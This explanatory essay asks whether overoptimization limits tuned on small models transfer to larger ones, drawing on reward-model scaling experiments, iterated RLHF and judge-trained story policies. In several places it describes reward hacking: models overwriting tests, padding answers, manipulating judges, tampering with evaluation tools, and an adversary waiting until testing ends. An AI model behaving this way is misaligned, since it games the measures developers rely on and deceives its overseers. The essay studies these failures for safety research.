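# Whether small-scale overoptimization experiments give warning of failures in more capable systems

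## What tuning on a weaker model assumes

Overoptimization can occur when developers train an AI system on an imperfect measure of what they want. At first, the measure and the desired behaviour improve together, but past some point the measure keeps improving while the behaviour gets worse. Developers guard against this largely by running experiments to find the turning point, then setting limits that stop training before it. Because large models are expensive to train, many of these experiments use smaller or weaker models, and developers apply the resulting limits to larger ones. This works only if the small model's behaviour predicts the large model's, which it may not.

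In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses school exams as an example. Marks track understanding fairly well when little depends on them. If a school offers a modest prize for good marks, pupils study more and understand more. If their whole future depends on marks, some pupils start to memorise old answers or cheat, and marks go up while understanding does not.

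### Training against a score

In reinforcement learning, a system produces outputs, each output gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible outputs or actions in each situation. For a chatbot, the situation is a user's request and the possible outputs are all the answers it could write.

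The true reward measures what the developer wants. Developers usually can't compute it millions of times in a training run, so they train the model to increase a proxy reward instead. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the "proxy gap" for a given request and answer as the true reward minus the proxy reward. Reward hacking means getting a high proxy reward in a way that fails the intended task. For example, a chatbot may pad its answers because raters liked long ones, or a coding model may rewrite the test that checks its program.

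Some proxy rewards are plain programs, such as a set of software tests, and others are reward models. A developer builds a reward model by showing people pairs of answers to the same request, recording which they prefer, and training a second model to predict the choice. The reward model gives each answer a score. In the standard version, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where *a* and *b* are the two scores. If A scores one point higher than B, that chance is 73 per cent. The developer then trains the original model to produce answers with higher scores.

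Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of an experiment. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of human judges. They stipulated that its score, the gold reward, was the true reward. Because they could compute this score at any point, they could fit smooth curves to its rise and fall.

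Overoptimization is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on fresh ones. Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* of a 2026 course on training language models that an overoptimized model improves at the proxy on fresh examples too, and that the fault is in the proxy as a measure. Testing the model on held-out questions therefore does not reveal overoptimization, and the developer needs a second, better measure.

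### Distance, budgets and stopping

To say how hard training has pushed, researchers commonly report how far the policy has moved from where it started. The usual gauge is the KL divergence, named after Kullback and Leibler. With π for the trained policy and π₀ for the starting one, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

and the unit, because the logarithm is the natural one, is the nat. Take an invented coding model with only two possible outputs: it repairs the program, or it overwrites the test. Suppose the starting policy overwrites the test 1 per cent of the time and the trained policy does so half the time. The divergence is

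$$0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} \approx -0.342 + 1.956 = 1.614 \text{ nats.}$$

Moving from even odds to 90–10 produces a much smaller KL divergence, about 0.37 nats, because neither output was rare to begin with. The formula doesn't take into account whether an output is good or bad, so making the 1 per cent output common would have produced the same 1.614 nats if it had been a brilliant repair.

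Real models have far too many possible outputs to sum over. As Lambert explains in *Lecture 10*, developers instead sample answers from the trained policy, compute the log-probability of each under both policies, and average the differences.

A KL budget is a limit on the divergence that training may use. In the two-output example, a budget of 1 nat would let test-overwriting grow from 1 per cent of outputs to at most about 36 per cent. Developers usually impose such a limit indirectly, by subtracting from the reward a penalty proportional to the divergence. Lambert recounts that the first researchers to train language models on human preferences picked a target divergence and used a controller to adjust the penalty. The penalty grew by up to 2 per cent per update when the policy drifted too far, and shrank when it stayed too close. Runs with different random seeds then ended at the same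 divergence.

Early stopping is cruder than a KL penalty. The developer ends training at a chosen step or signal, before the true reward is expected to fall. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a trial if the KL divergence grows by more than a set proportion for several consecutive steps, though the rule is meant there to weed out poor settings with less compute. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping sooner, although they suspected that this result was sensitive to the training settings.

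The KL penalty is no longer universal. Lambert reports that several 2026 recipes for models that use tools, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, leave it out, partly to speed up learning. He also thinks rewards that a program can verify are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models are, though he notes that models trained on them do exploit graders and test harnesses. Without the penalty, developers still need to limit training by choosing how long to train, at what learning rate and on which tasks, and testing those choices on a small model still takes less compute.

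### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) names four kinds of failure. The basketball and umbrella examples below come from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019).

- Regressional: choosing by an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors, so a basketball team picked on height alone plays worse than its height would suggest.
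- Extremal: pushing the proxy to extreme values leads into a region where its old relation to the goal no longer holds.
- Causal: the proxy goes along with the goal without producing it, so carrying an umbrella does not bring rain.
- Adversarial: an agent with different goals manipulates the proxy.

According to *Embedded Agency*, the four kinds of Goodhart failure tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization: regressional first, then causal, extremal, and adversarial. This ordering is rough and rests on argument rather than experiment. If it is right, a developer who has only optimized weakly may have seen only the milder kinds.

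### The measure-then-adjust loop

The procedure for tuning a limit on a small model goes roughly as follows.

1. Train the small model on the proxy reward and save copies along the way.
2. Measure the true reward of each copy, as well as possible, and find where it peaks.
3. Set a limit somewhat short of the peak, such as a KL budget or a number of training steps.
4. Train a larger model under that limit, adjusted for size if there is a rule for adjusting it.
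5. Measure the larger model's true reward and look for new kinds of failure.
6. Correct what has gone wrong by tightening the limit or repairing the score, and carry the result forward to the next model.

The second step is harder than it sounds, because the true reward is the very thing the developer could not compute. Human raters can judge a few saved copies. Anthropic researchers found a cheaper check in 2022, which Lambert describes: they split their preference data in half, trained one reward model on each half, trained the policy against one of the two, and scored it with both. A widening gap between the scores means that the policy is exploiting quirks of the reward model it trained on. (Quirks common to both halves of the data stay hidden.)

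*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes a developer who lacks the computing power to search for the best settings on a large model, and so searches on a small one and hopes to deduce the large model's settings from the result. The developer multiplies the small model's best setting by the ratio of a reference value for the large model to one for the small model. This depends on choosing the right reference values, since a careless choice carries no guarantee that the large model will even outperform the small one.

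The approach has a good record in some parts of model building. *αTransfer* (2026) gives examples, including a method for carrying learning rates from small models to large ones and another that used a 280-million-parameter model to choose the mix of training text for an 8-billion-parameter model. Carrying over a range instead of a single best value also helps. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) studied how to divide an annotation budget between example answers and reinforcement learning, and found that the range of nearly best divisions transferred across model sizes more reliably than the best one did. All of these examples concern efficiency, where a poor transfer results in a somewhat worse model.

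For reward hacking, most of the work is in the later steps. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) describes researchers going back and forth between spotting hacks in a model's outputs, intervening against them, and monitoring for new ones.

### What has to be true for the loop to be safe

Four assumptions carry the weight.

One assumption is that failures are visible before they become serious. The developer's measurements must detect the problem while it is still mild, which depends on how much they sample as well as on what they look for. If one output in 10,000 is harmful, a check of 1,000 outputs will contain no harmful ones about 90 per cent of the time. A problem can also be hidden deliberately. *Embedded Agency* points out that an adversary has reason to wait until testing is over before manipulating a measure, in which case the developer would see a clean test result whether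 or not the system was adversarial.

Failure must also grow slowly compared with the interval between measurements. Suppose the true reward falls by one point every hundred training steps and the developer measures it every two hundred. Each measurement then shows a loss of two points, which leaves time to respond. If the reward instead falls by fifty points in a hundred steps, the developer sees a good model at one measurement and a badly degraded one at the next. When the comparison is between models, the interval is a difference in size, often a large one, and narrowing it means paying to train models of intermediate sizes.

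Tuning on a weaker model also assumes that the safe limit stays the same as capability grows, or changes in a way the developer can predict. Evidence from ordinary training settings is mixed. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained five models of one family, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They note that developers commonly reuse settings across related models, implicitly assuming that the settings transfer. On their main dataset, the best value found for the pull towards the starting policy was the same at all five sizes, though it lay at the edge of the range they tried. The best learning rate mostly fell as size increased. When they ranked nine combinations of the two settings by chat quality, the two smallest models broadly agreed with each other, as did the three largest.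 But every correlation between the two groups was negative, so combinations that did well below 2 billion parameters tended to do badly from 4 billion up. They trained each combination only once, and they measured answer quality rather than the point at which a proxy and a true reward diverge, so a limit against overoptimization might transfer better or worse than these settings did.

Finally, tuning on a weaker model assumes that the larger model will fail in the same way. If a small model pads its answers, a developer may penalise length, but that will not stop a larger model from editing its own tests. Wang and colleagues' survey proposes that as models grow more capable, their hacking escalates from exploiting surface features like length, to fabricating reasoning and manipulating the judge, and then to tampering with the files and tools used to run the evaluation. Gao and colleagues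 similarly advised caution in extrapolating their own trends, because they thought their models were too weak for adversarial strategies but expected that later models might manage them.

### Gradual and threshold onset

A failure has a gradual onset if it grows in small steps, so measurements show it while it is still mild. It has a threshold onset if it is absent or negligible up to some level of capability or training and becomes large soon after. The table gives invented true-reward scores, out of 100, for models of increasing size that a developer trained under the same fixed limit.

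| Model size (billions of parameters) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual onset | 60 | 64 | 67 | 68 | 67 | 64 | 58 |
| Threshold onset | 60 | 64 | 67 | 68 | 69 | 70 | 22 |

The rows are identical up to 8 billion parameters, so a developer who stops there cannot know which one describes future models. In the gradual case, the score drops by one point at 16 billion, which may be noise, and by another three points at 32 billion, which is harder to dismiss. The developer can then tighten the limit, having lost little. In the threshold case, the scores at 16 and 32 billion are the best so far, so they look like evidence that the limit works and perhaps could be looser.

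Manheim and Garrabrant give a small formal model of how this can happen, which they call a change in regime and classify as extremal. Let *M* be the proxy and *G* the goal. Up to some value *a* of the proxy, *G* = *M* + *x*; above it, *G* = *M* + *y*. Observations below *a* determine *x* but give no information about *y*, however many there are. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Calm-weather records may correctly relate its readings to storm damage and still mislead in a gale.

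Such a threshold may be a point in training time. In that case, a single model behaves well for many steps and badly soon after. Deng and colleagues define onset this way, as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled outputs are hacks. The change harms the run, but the developer can go back to a copy saved before it and stop the next run sooner. If a small model goes through the same change, the developer at least learns that the change exists.

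A threshold may instead lie along model capability, which is harder for the loop to handle because the small model may never reach it however long it trains. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs that the policy sometimes produces. Overwriting a test, for example, might take several steps in the right order. If a small model produces that sequence once in ten million attempts, a training run that samples 100,000 outputs has about a 1 per cent chance of including it even once, so training almost certainly has no hack to reinforce. If a larger model produces it once in a thousand attempts, the same run contains about a hundred examples, each with a high score. The hacking could therefore appear suddenly even if the underlying skill grew smoothly from one model to the next. Sudden shifts with model size have appeared in simulated traffic and epidemic control. When the threshold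 is of this kind, the developer cannot detect the failure until it has paid to train the larger model and measured it.

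## Smooth curves in the 2022 reward-model experiments

Much of the expectation that overoptimization sets in gradually comes from experiments that Gao and colleagues ran at OpenAI in 2022. They optimized language models hard against imperfect reward models and found that, on average, the gold reward rose, flattened and then fell along curves that simple formulas could describe. Someone who knew only these curves would have expected to catch later failures while they were still mild.

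### A large reward model in place of people

The gold reward came from a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, its instruction-following model. The proxies were smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. To train them, the researchers had a policy write pairs of answers to the same prompt and marked the answer that the gold model scored higher as preferred. They made 100,000 of these comparisons and kept a tenth for testing. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which reused the design, explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxies because human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture fully, and the difference in size imitates that.

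The researchers then pushed on each proxy in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the policy writes *n* answers to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Nobody retrains the policy, but the chosen answers follow a different distribution from the policy's ordinary ones, and the KL divergence between the two depends only on *n*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats from the initial policy. The other method was reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself. In nearly all of these runs the researchers set the KL penalty to zero, so training did not penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point.

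The researchers shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. A gold reward below zero therefore means that optimization made the model worse. They also scaled the gold reward so that one unit was one standard deviation.

### Two formulas

KL divergence behaves roughly like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues worked with its square root, *d*. For best-of-*n* sampling the gold reward followed

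$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

and for reinforcement learning

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d).$$

In both, *a* determines how fast the gold reward rises and *b* how quickly the rise slows. Each method has its own values of *a* and *b*, which also depend on the reward model. The best-of-*n* curve is a parabola that peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b*, where the gold reward is *a*²/4*b*, and returns to zero at *d* = *a*/*b*. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives *a*/2*b* as the maximum score.) The reinforcement-learning curve falls more gently because the logarithm of *d* grows more slowly than *d*.

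The researchers chose both formulas by trying various shapes and keeping the ones that fitted and extrapolated best, not by deriving them from a theory. They acknowledge that the reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite. Replacing ln *d* with ln(1 + *d*) fixes this problem but made the extrapolations substantially worse.

The researchers interpreted *a* and *b* using the four kinds of Goodhart failure. Suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Choosing answers by proxy then partly selects for noise, so the gold reward rises by only a fraction of the rise in the proxy. That fraction is the gold reward's variance divided by the sum of the gold reward and noise variances. This is regressional failure, and it lowers *a*. It can't make the gold reward fall, because the fraction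 is always positive. The researchers therefore attributed the fall, and most of *b*, to extremal failure, in which the policy moves on to answers unlike any the reward model was trained on, where its scores are less reliable. On this reading, *b* measures how much a reward model's accuracy deteriorates on unfamiliar answers.

### How well the curves predicted

In the best test, the researchers used the best-of-*n* formula to predict results in advance. They had settled on the formula after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it held when they ran the experiment up to *n* = 60,000, about 10 nats. Although *n* increased sixtyfold, *d*, the variable that the formula uses, increased by only about 30 per cent, from 2.4 to 3.2.

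For reinforcement learning, they fitted the formula to the early part of each run and compared its predictions with the rest. This was a weaker test because they had already looked at the full curves when choosing the formula. The proxy reward was harder to predict than the gold reward. No formula they tried fitted it well, and extrapolations of it were too low.

The smooth curves are also averages over many prompts. The paper lists the answers that a proxy with 12 million parameters scored highest for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 30 was a muddled sentence about stirring liquid, at −0.15, and the best of 100 was about a tornado, at −0.34, although the proxy reward had kept rising. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, at 0.55. The gold reward on this one question thus fell and rose sharply.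 A developer worried about a rare and severe failure on particular requests would learn little about it from the average curve.

Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really intend, and that reward models may make correlated errors, which would make the gold model a poor substitute for a person. All their reward models came from the GPT-3 family. Human judgement might diverge from a reward model more abruptly than a larger model from the same family does, and the experiments can't show whether it would.

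A KL penalty acted much like early stopping: whatever the penalty, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty also raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, but with no measurable gain in gold reward. If this holds generally, a developer setting a limit on optimization only has to find the right distance and can enforce it by whatever means is convenient.

Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* sampling to reach its peak gold reward and to fall from it. Best-of-*n* searches close to the starting policy, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of *n*. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from where the last one ended, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. So a KL budget found in best-of-*n* experiments can't be applied directly to reinforcement learning, even with the same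 policy and reward model. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, though reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold reward.

### Larger reward models and more data

With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters, both coefficients changed smoothly as the reward model grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of its size. The pattern was simpler for reinforcement learning, where a single value of *a* fit every reward model and only *b* fell. This part of the paper most resembles tuning on a small system and extrapolating. Someone who had measured *b* for a few small reward models could have drawn a line through the values and estimated where the peak would lie for a larger one.

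The researchers also trained two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters, but these judged comparisons hardly better than chance, and the researchers left them out because they were off the trend. Reward models of every size also learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and all improved above that. Going over the same 2,000 comparisons four times barely helped, while using four times as many comparisons helped a good deal. This threshold is fairly harmless, since a developer can see from the test comparisons that the reward model is useless before training any policy against it.

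Above the floor, more data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but the coefficients did not follow a clean trend. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied the effect of data further in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and picked the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold reward they could reach grew very slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With noise-free labels, this curve explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation, although a plain logarithm fit almost as well for the smallest proxy. They also derived a KL budget from the amount of data, but did not test the law by training a policy.

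### What a misplaced budget costs

The reinforcement-learning formula gives the best stopping point directly. The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero:

$$R'(d) = a - b\ln d - b = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\,a/b-1}.$$

The best KL budget is the square of this, and substituting *d*\* back into the formula gives a peak gold reward of *b d*\*.

In an invented case with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, the gold reward peaks at 5.02, where *d*\* = e³ ≈ 20.1 and the KL divergence is about 403 nats. If the next system has *b* = 0.30, the gold reward peaks at 3.09, where *d*\* ≈ 10.3 and the KL divergence is about 106 nats. Raising *b* by a fifth cuts the KL divergence at the peak by almost three quarters because *b* appears in an exponent.

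If the developer carries the budget over from the first system, the second model still ends up clearly better than when training began, even though the budget is too large by a factor of almost four. Training the second system to 403 nats gives a gold reward of 20.1 × (1 − 0.30 × 3) ≈ 2.01, which is about 65 per cent of the attainable 3.09.

The same holds whatever the coefficients are. If *c* is the distance travelled divided by the best distance, the share of the peak gain that remains is *c*(1 − ln *c*) for reinforcement learning and *c*(2 − *c*) for best-of-*n*. In terms of KL divergence:

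| KL divergence used, as a multiple of the best | ¼ | ½ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning | 85% | 95% | 100% | 92% | 61% | −48% |
| Share of peak gain, best-of-*n* | 75% | 91% | 100% | 83% | 0% | −368% |

A developer who trains to twice the best KL divergence in reinforcement learning loses 8 per cent of the gain. A loss that small may go unnoticed, but it also doesn't matter much, and serious losses are easy to measure. This makes the measure-then-adjust loop safe on a smooth curve.

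A gradual loss can still be large. In the invented case, keeping the 403-nat budget while *b* rises to one third removes the whole gain, and at *b* = 0.35 the model ends up worse than it started. A developer who checked the gold reward only at the end of the run would be unpleasantly surprised, but one who checked it along the way would see it peak and then decline over hundreds of nats, with plenty of time to stop.

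Underestimating *b* also does more harm than overestimating it. In the experiments *b* fell as the reward model grew, so a budget tuned on a small reward model would be too tight for a larger one. In the invented case, if *b* falls from 0.30 to 0.25 and the budget stays at 106 nats, the policy still gets about 86 per cent of the attainable gain. But *b* could rise with the size of the policy, if a more capable policy were better at finding the flaws in the same reward model.

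### Refreshing the reward model

Developers need not train against one fixed reward model until it fails. They can collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers, train a new reward model on them, and carry on. Gao and colleagues did not test this, but they worked out what their formula implies for it. Suppose training covers a total distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model. If *a* and *b* are the same in every round and the distances simply add up, each round gains (*d*/*k*)(*a* − *b* ln(*d*/*k*)), and the total is

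$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d + b\ln k).$$

Refreshing therefore adds *b d* ln *k*. It doesn't reduce the losses that lower *a*, because each new reward model is as noisy as the last.

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.30, training to *d* = 10.3 in one round gains 3.09, and splitting the same distance into four rounds raises the gain to about 7.4. Training could also go further, since *k* rounds make the best distance *k* times as long and the peak gain *k* times as high. This assumes that every round repeats the first round's climb from the bottom, which is a strong assumption about the reward model. Very short rounds also rely on the curve near the origin, where the formula's slope is impossible. The researchers therefore expected the result to fail beyond some number of rounds, and left both assumptions for others to check.

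Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the fullest test in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model against a reward model built from human preferences. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy for four rounds against reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model as judge. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed at distances beyond about 200 nats and went negative. By the fourth, it stayed positive at those distances, and the gap between proxy and gold reward had narrowed. The improvement levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained in every training setup they tried.

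The most successful arrangement trained each new reward model on all the comparisons collected to date, so some of the benefit came from having more data. Training on only the latest comparisons also helped, though less, which means that fresh data was useful in itself.

How Wolf and colleagues handled the policy between rounds mattered more. They got the best results by resetting it to its starting point each time and retraining it against the improved reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula instead describes a policy that continues from where it stopped. When Wolf and colleagues tried that, a policy that had overoptimized in the early rounds failed to recover, and its average gold reward did not get above zero in the third or fourth round. This doesn't quite refute the formula, since it assumes short rounds and they let each round run well past its peak. It is still a reason to take overshooting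 seriously. On a smooth curve a developer can always go back to an earlier copy of the model, but correcting the reward and continuing to train may not repair the damage.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, refreshed the reward model without new labels by retraining it on the old comparisons, with more weight on pairs of answers that the current policy had become more likely to write. On a summarization task and a chatbot task, this produced better policies than ordinary training against a fixed reward model. For developers who do collect new comparisons, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that refreshing the reward model more often brings a larger benefit, but the computation required soon becomes burdensome.

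Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that refreshing can also backfire, because the policy writes the answers on which the next reward model trains. If the policy has found a type of bad answer that the reward model overrates, such answers fill the new training data, and retraining can entrench the error. In their simulation, the policy approached the true optimum and then drifted away from it. This was particularly likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and enlarging it helped substantially. In the formula, *b* would rise from one round to the next instead of staying constant. The simulation used a tiny network that retrained on its 50 most recent samples, so it may exaggerate the danger for a developer who keeps all the old comparisons, as Wolf and colleagues did. Still, it is a reason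 not to assume that each round resembles the last.

### Two sizes of policy

The 2022 experiments provide little evidence about what happens as the policy grows, which matters more to a developer moving to a more capable system than how hard the training pushes or how good the reward model is. Gao and colleagues compared two policies, of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started from a higher gold reward and gained less. Both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward, which indicates how far a policy has exploited the proxy, was almost identical. Repeating the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter reward model instead of the 12-million-parameter one gave similar results.

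The researchers had expected the larger policy to overoptimize sooner and called the result counterintuitive. They suggested that a larger policy may start out better at imitating the human examples it was trained on without being better at exploiting a reward model. They also warned that two sizes might be too few to reveal a trend. Wolf and colleagues nonetheless cite the result as part of their justification for studying a policy of only 410 million parameters.

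If the result generalised, developers could use the same KL budget for small and large policies. They would still need to adjust a limit stated in training steps, because the 6-billion-parameter policy diverged less from its starting point in the same number of steps. However, *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested a training method that does not penalise divergence from the starting policy. It reports severe overoptimization in a 2.8-billion-parameter model at KL divergences that did not immediately cause collapse in the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter models.

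### Training on preferences directly

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same curves in direct alignment algorithms, which train a policy without a separate reward model. These algorithms, the best known of which is direct preference optimization (DPO), adjust the policy directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one while pulling the policy towards its starting point. It wasn't obvious that overoptimization would occur, since there is no separate proxy for the policy to exploit.

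The researchers trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three direct alignment algorithms and seven strengths of pull toward the starting model. In place of the gold reward, they used the share of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. Overoptimization did occur, as this share rose and then fell with increasing KL divergence. With a weak pull, the models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) later reported peaks at 30 to 40 per cent of the training data.

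The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in *d*, the form of the best-of-*n* formula, fitted about equally well. The replication therefore supports a smooth hump more than it supports either equation. A smooth hump is enough for the argument about budgets, which needs only a curve that bends slowly around its peak.

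Model size made a clear difference this time. Under the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and began to overoptimize almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was the least prone to it. The smallest model also relied most on answer length, a simple feature that correlates with quality. A developer who tuned on the small model would have stopped training the large one too early, which does less harm than stopping too late.

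The experiment by Rafailov and colleagues can't show that larger policies are safer, because in direct alignment the policy is also the reward model. The reward it implicitly assigns to an answer is proportional to the logarithm of how much more likely that answer has become since training began. Enlarging the policy therefore enlarges the reward model too, and the 2022 experiments had already found that larger reward models are less prone to overoptimization. For systems that become more capable than their overseers, the relevant case is a stronger policy optimizing a proxy that has not improved, which the experiment could not isolate.

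Another limit is that the 2022 models were weak, and Gao and colleagues thought them incapable of adversarial strategies. They raised the possibility that their trends would break abruptly once models began to manipulate a reward model deliberately. A value of *b* measured on policies that find a reward model's mistakes by accident would then be of little use for predicting what happens when a policy seeks them out.

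## Larger policies that passed their peak sooner

The two policies in the 2022 experiments peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, which suggested that a limit found on a small policy might suit a larger one. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared four sizes of policy and found that, under one kind of proxy, the largest passed its peak long before the smaller ones did. A developer who chose a stopping step on the smaller policies would have trained the largest for about three and a half times too long.

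### Stories, judges and ratings

The policies wrote short stories in response to prompts. Their training signal came from generative reward models (here called judges), which are language models that read two stories and write out which is better. The 2022 reward models instead gave each answer a number.

The gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of human-written stories from Reddit, with readers' votes taken as a sign of which story people preferred. Its verdicts served as the training labels for the proxy judges, which had 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters.

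Each size of judge came in two types. A bare-verdict judge output only its choice and was trained to imitate the gold labels. A reasoning judge wrote out its reasoning before its verdict and was trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded a correct verdict regardless of the reasoning. Because the two types differed in both output and training method, the experiment can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

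The policies had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and were trained with online DPO, in which the current policy writes pairs of stories and the judge picks the winner of each pair. The judge therefore compares new stories throughout training, whereas the 2024 experiments used preference pairs fixed in advance. The researchers tried each of eight pairings of policy size and judge size once with each type of judge.

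To follow quality, they saved copies of each policy during training, had the gold evaluator compare the copies' stories, and turned the results into Elo ratings, the scale used for chess players. If two copies have ratings *R*₁ and *R*₂, the estimated chance that the evaluator prefers a story from the first is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_1 - R_2)/400}}.$$

A contestant with a 100-point lead wins 64 per cent of comparisons, and one with a 300-point lead wins 85 per cent. Ratings from separately fitted groups of contestants can't be subtracted from one another.

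### Borrowing a stopping step

With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the gold ratings of the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter policies peaked near the end of the roughly 460 recorded steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. The largest policy still had the highest peak, so size helped as long as training stopped in time.

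Suppose a developer trains the 1.7-billion-parameter policy, finds its best checkpoint near step 460, and uses that step as the limit for the 8-billion-parameter policy. The larger policy would then train for about 330 steps past its peak. The developer would have had no warning from testing the even smaller policy too. Both small policies might have kept improving with more training, in which case the limit could have been even further off. Testing the 4-billion-parameter policy would have shown that the peak differs between policy sizes, but its best step, 320, would still have been 190 steps too late for the largest policy.

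The paper gives no final rating for the 8-billion-parameter policy, so the closest substitute is the 4-billion-parameter one. Its gold rating fell from 803 at step 320 to 501 at step 460, which by the formula means the gold evaluator would prefer the earlier copy's stories about 85 per cent of the time. A developer watching only the proxy, the policy's own judge, would have seen the rating rise steadily from 1,808 to 1,972 over the same steps, which means that judge would prefer the later copy about 72 per cent of the time.

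The 8-billion-parameter policy would overshoot by more than twice as many steps, so it may have lost more. But across all eight runs with reasoning judges, ratings fell by an average of only 130 points from their peak to the end of the run, and that average includes runs that peaked late and had little time to fall. Single ratings are also noisy. For example, the 4-billion-parameter policy's rating dropped from 577 to 501 in its last ten steps.

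The largest policy's gold rating declined gradually enough that anyone measuring it every few dozen steps could have stopped training in time. The danger is in skipping that measurement and trusting a stopping point taken from smaller policies. A steady shift across sizes can also look like a threshold when every run has the same length, because neither a policy that would peak at step 600 nor one that would peak at step 5,000 shows a peak within 460 steps.

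The judge's size also matters. The table lists the six reasoning-judge runs for which the paper reports when the gold rating peaked, ordered by the judge's size relative to the policy's.

| Policy (billions of parameters) | Reasoning judge (billions of parameters) | Judge size ÷ policy size | Step of gold peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 6.7 | near the end |
| 4 | 14 | 3.5 | 440 |
| 1.7 | 4 | 2.4 | near the end |
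| 4 | 8 | 2 | 460 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | about 320 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.5 | about 130 |

The peak came well before the end of the run only when the policy was at least as large as its judge. If this pattern held generally, a developer who enlarged the judge along with the policy could stop at roughly the same step. But the pattern is based on six single runs, and the peaks for the two larger judges come from a separately fitted set of ratings. Raychev and colleagues suggest that a larger policy may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but they did not identify the mechanism.

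### The same policy under bare verdicts

Under a 4-billion-parameter bare-verdict judge, larger policies had higher gold ratings, and the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at step 450. Applying a small policy's 460-step limit to it would have done almost no harm. The run that peaked at step 130 used the same policy, judge size and label source, so policy size alone doesn't determine the stopping point.

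Bare-verdict judges produced the higher peak in seven of the eight pairings, and their peaks averaged 126 points higher across all eight. Their policies also kept more of their gains, losing an average of 60 points between peak and final rating.

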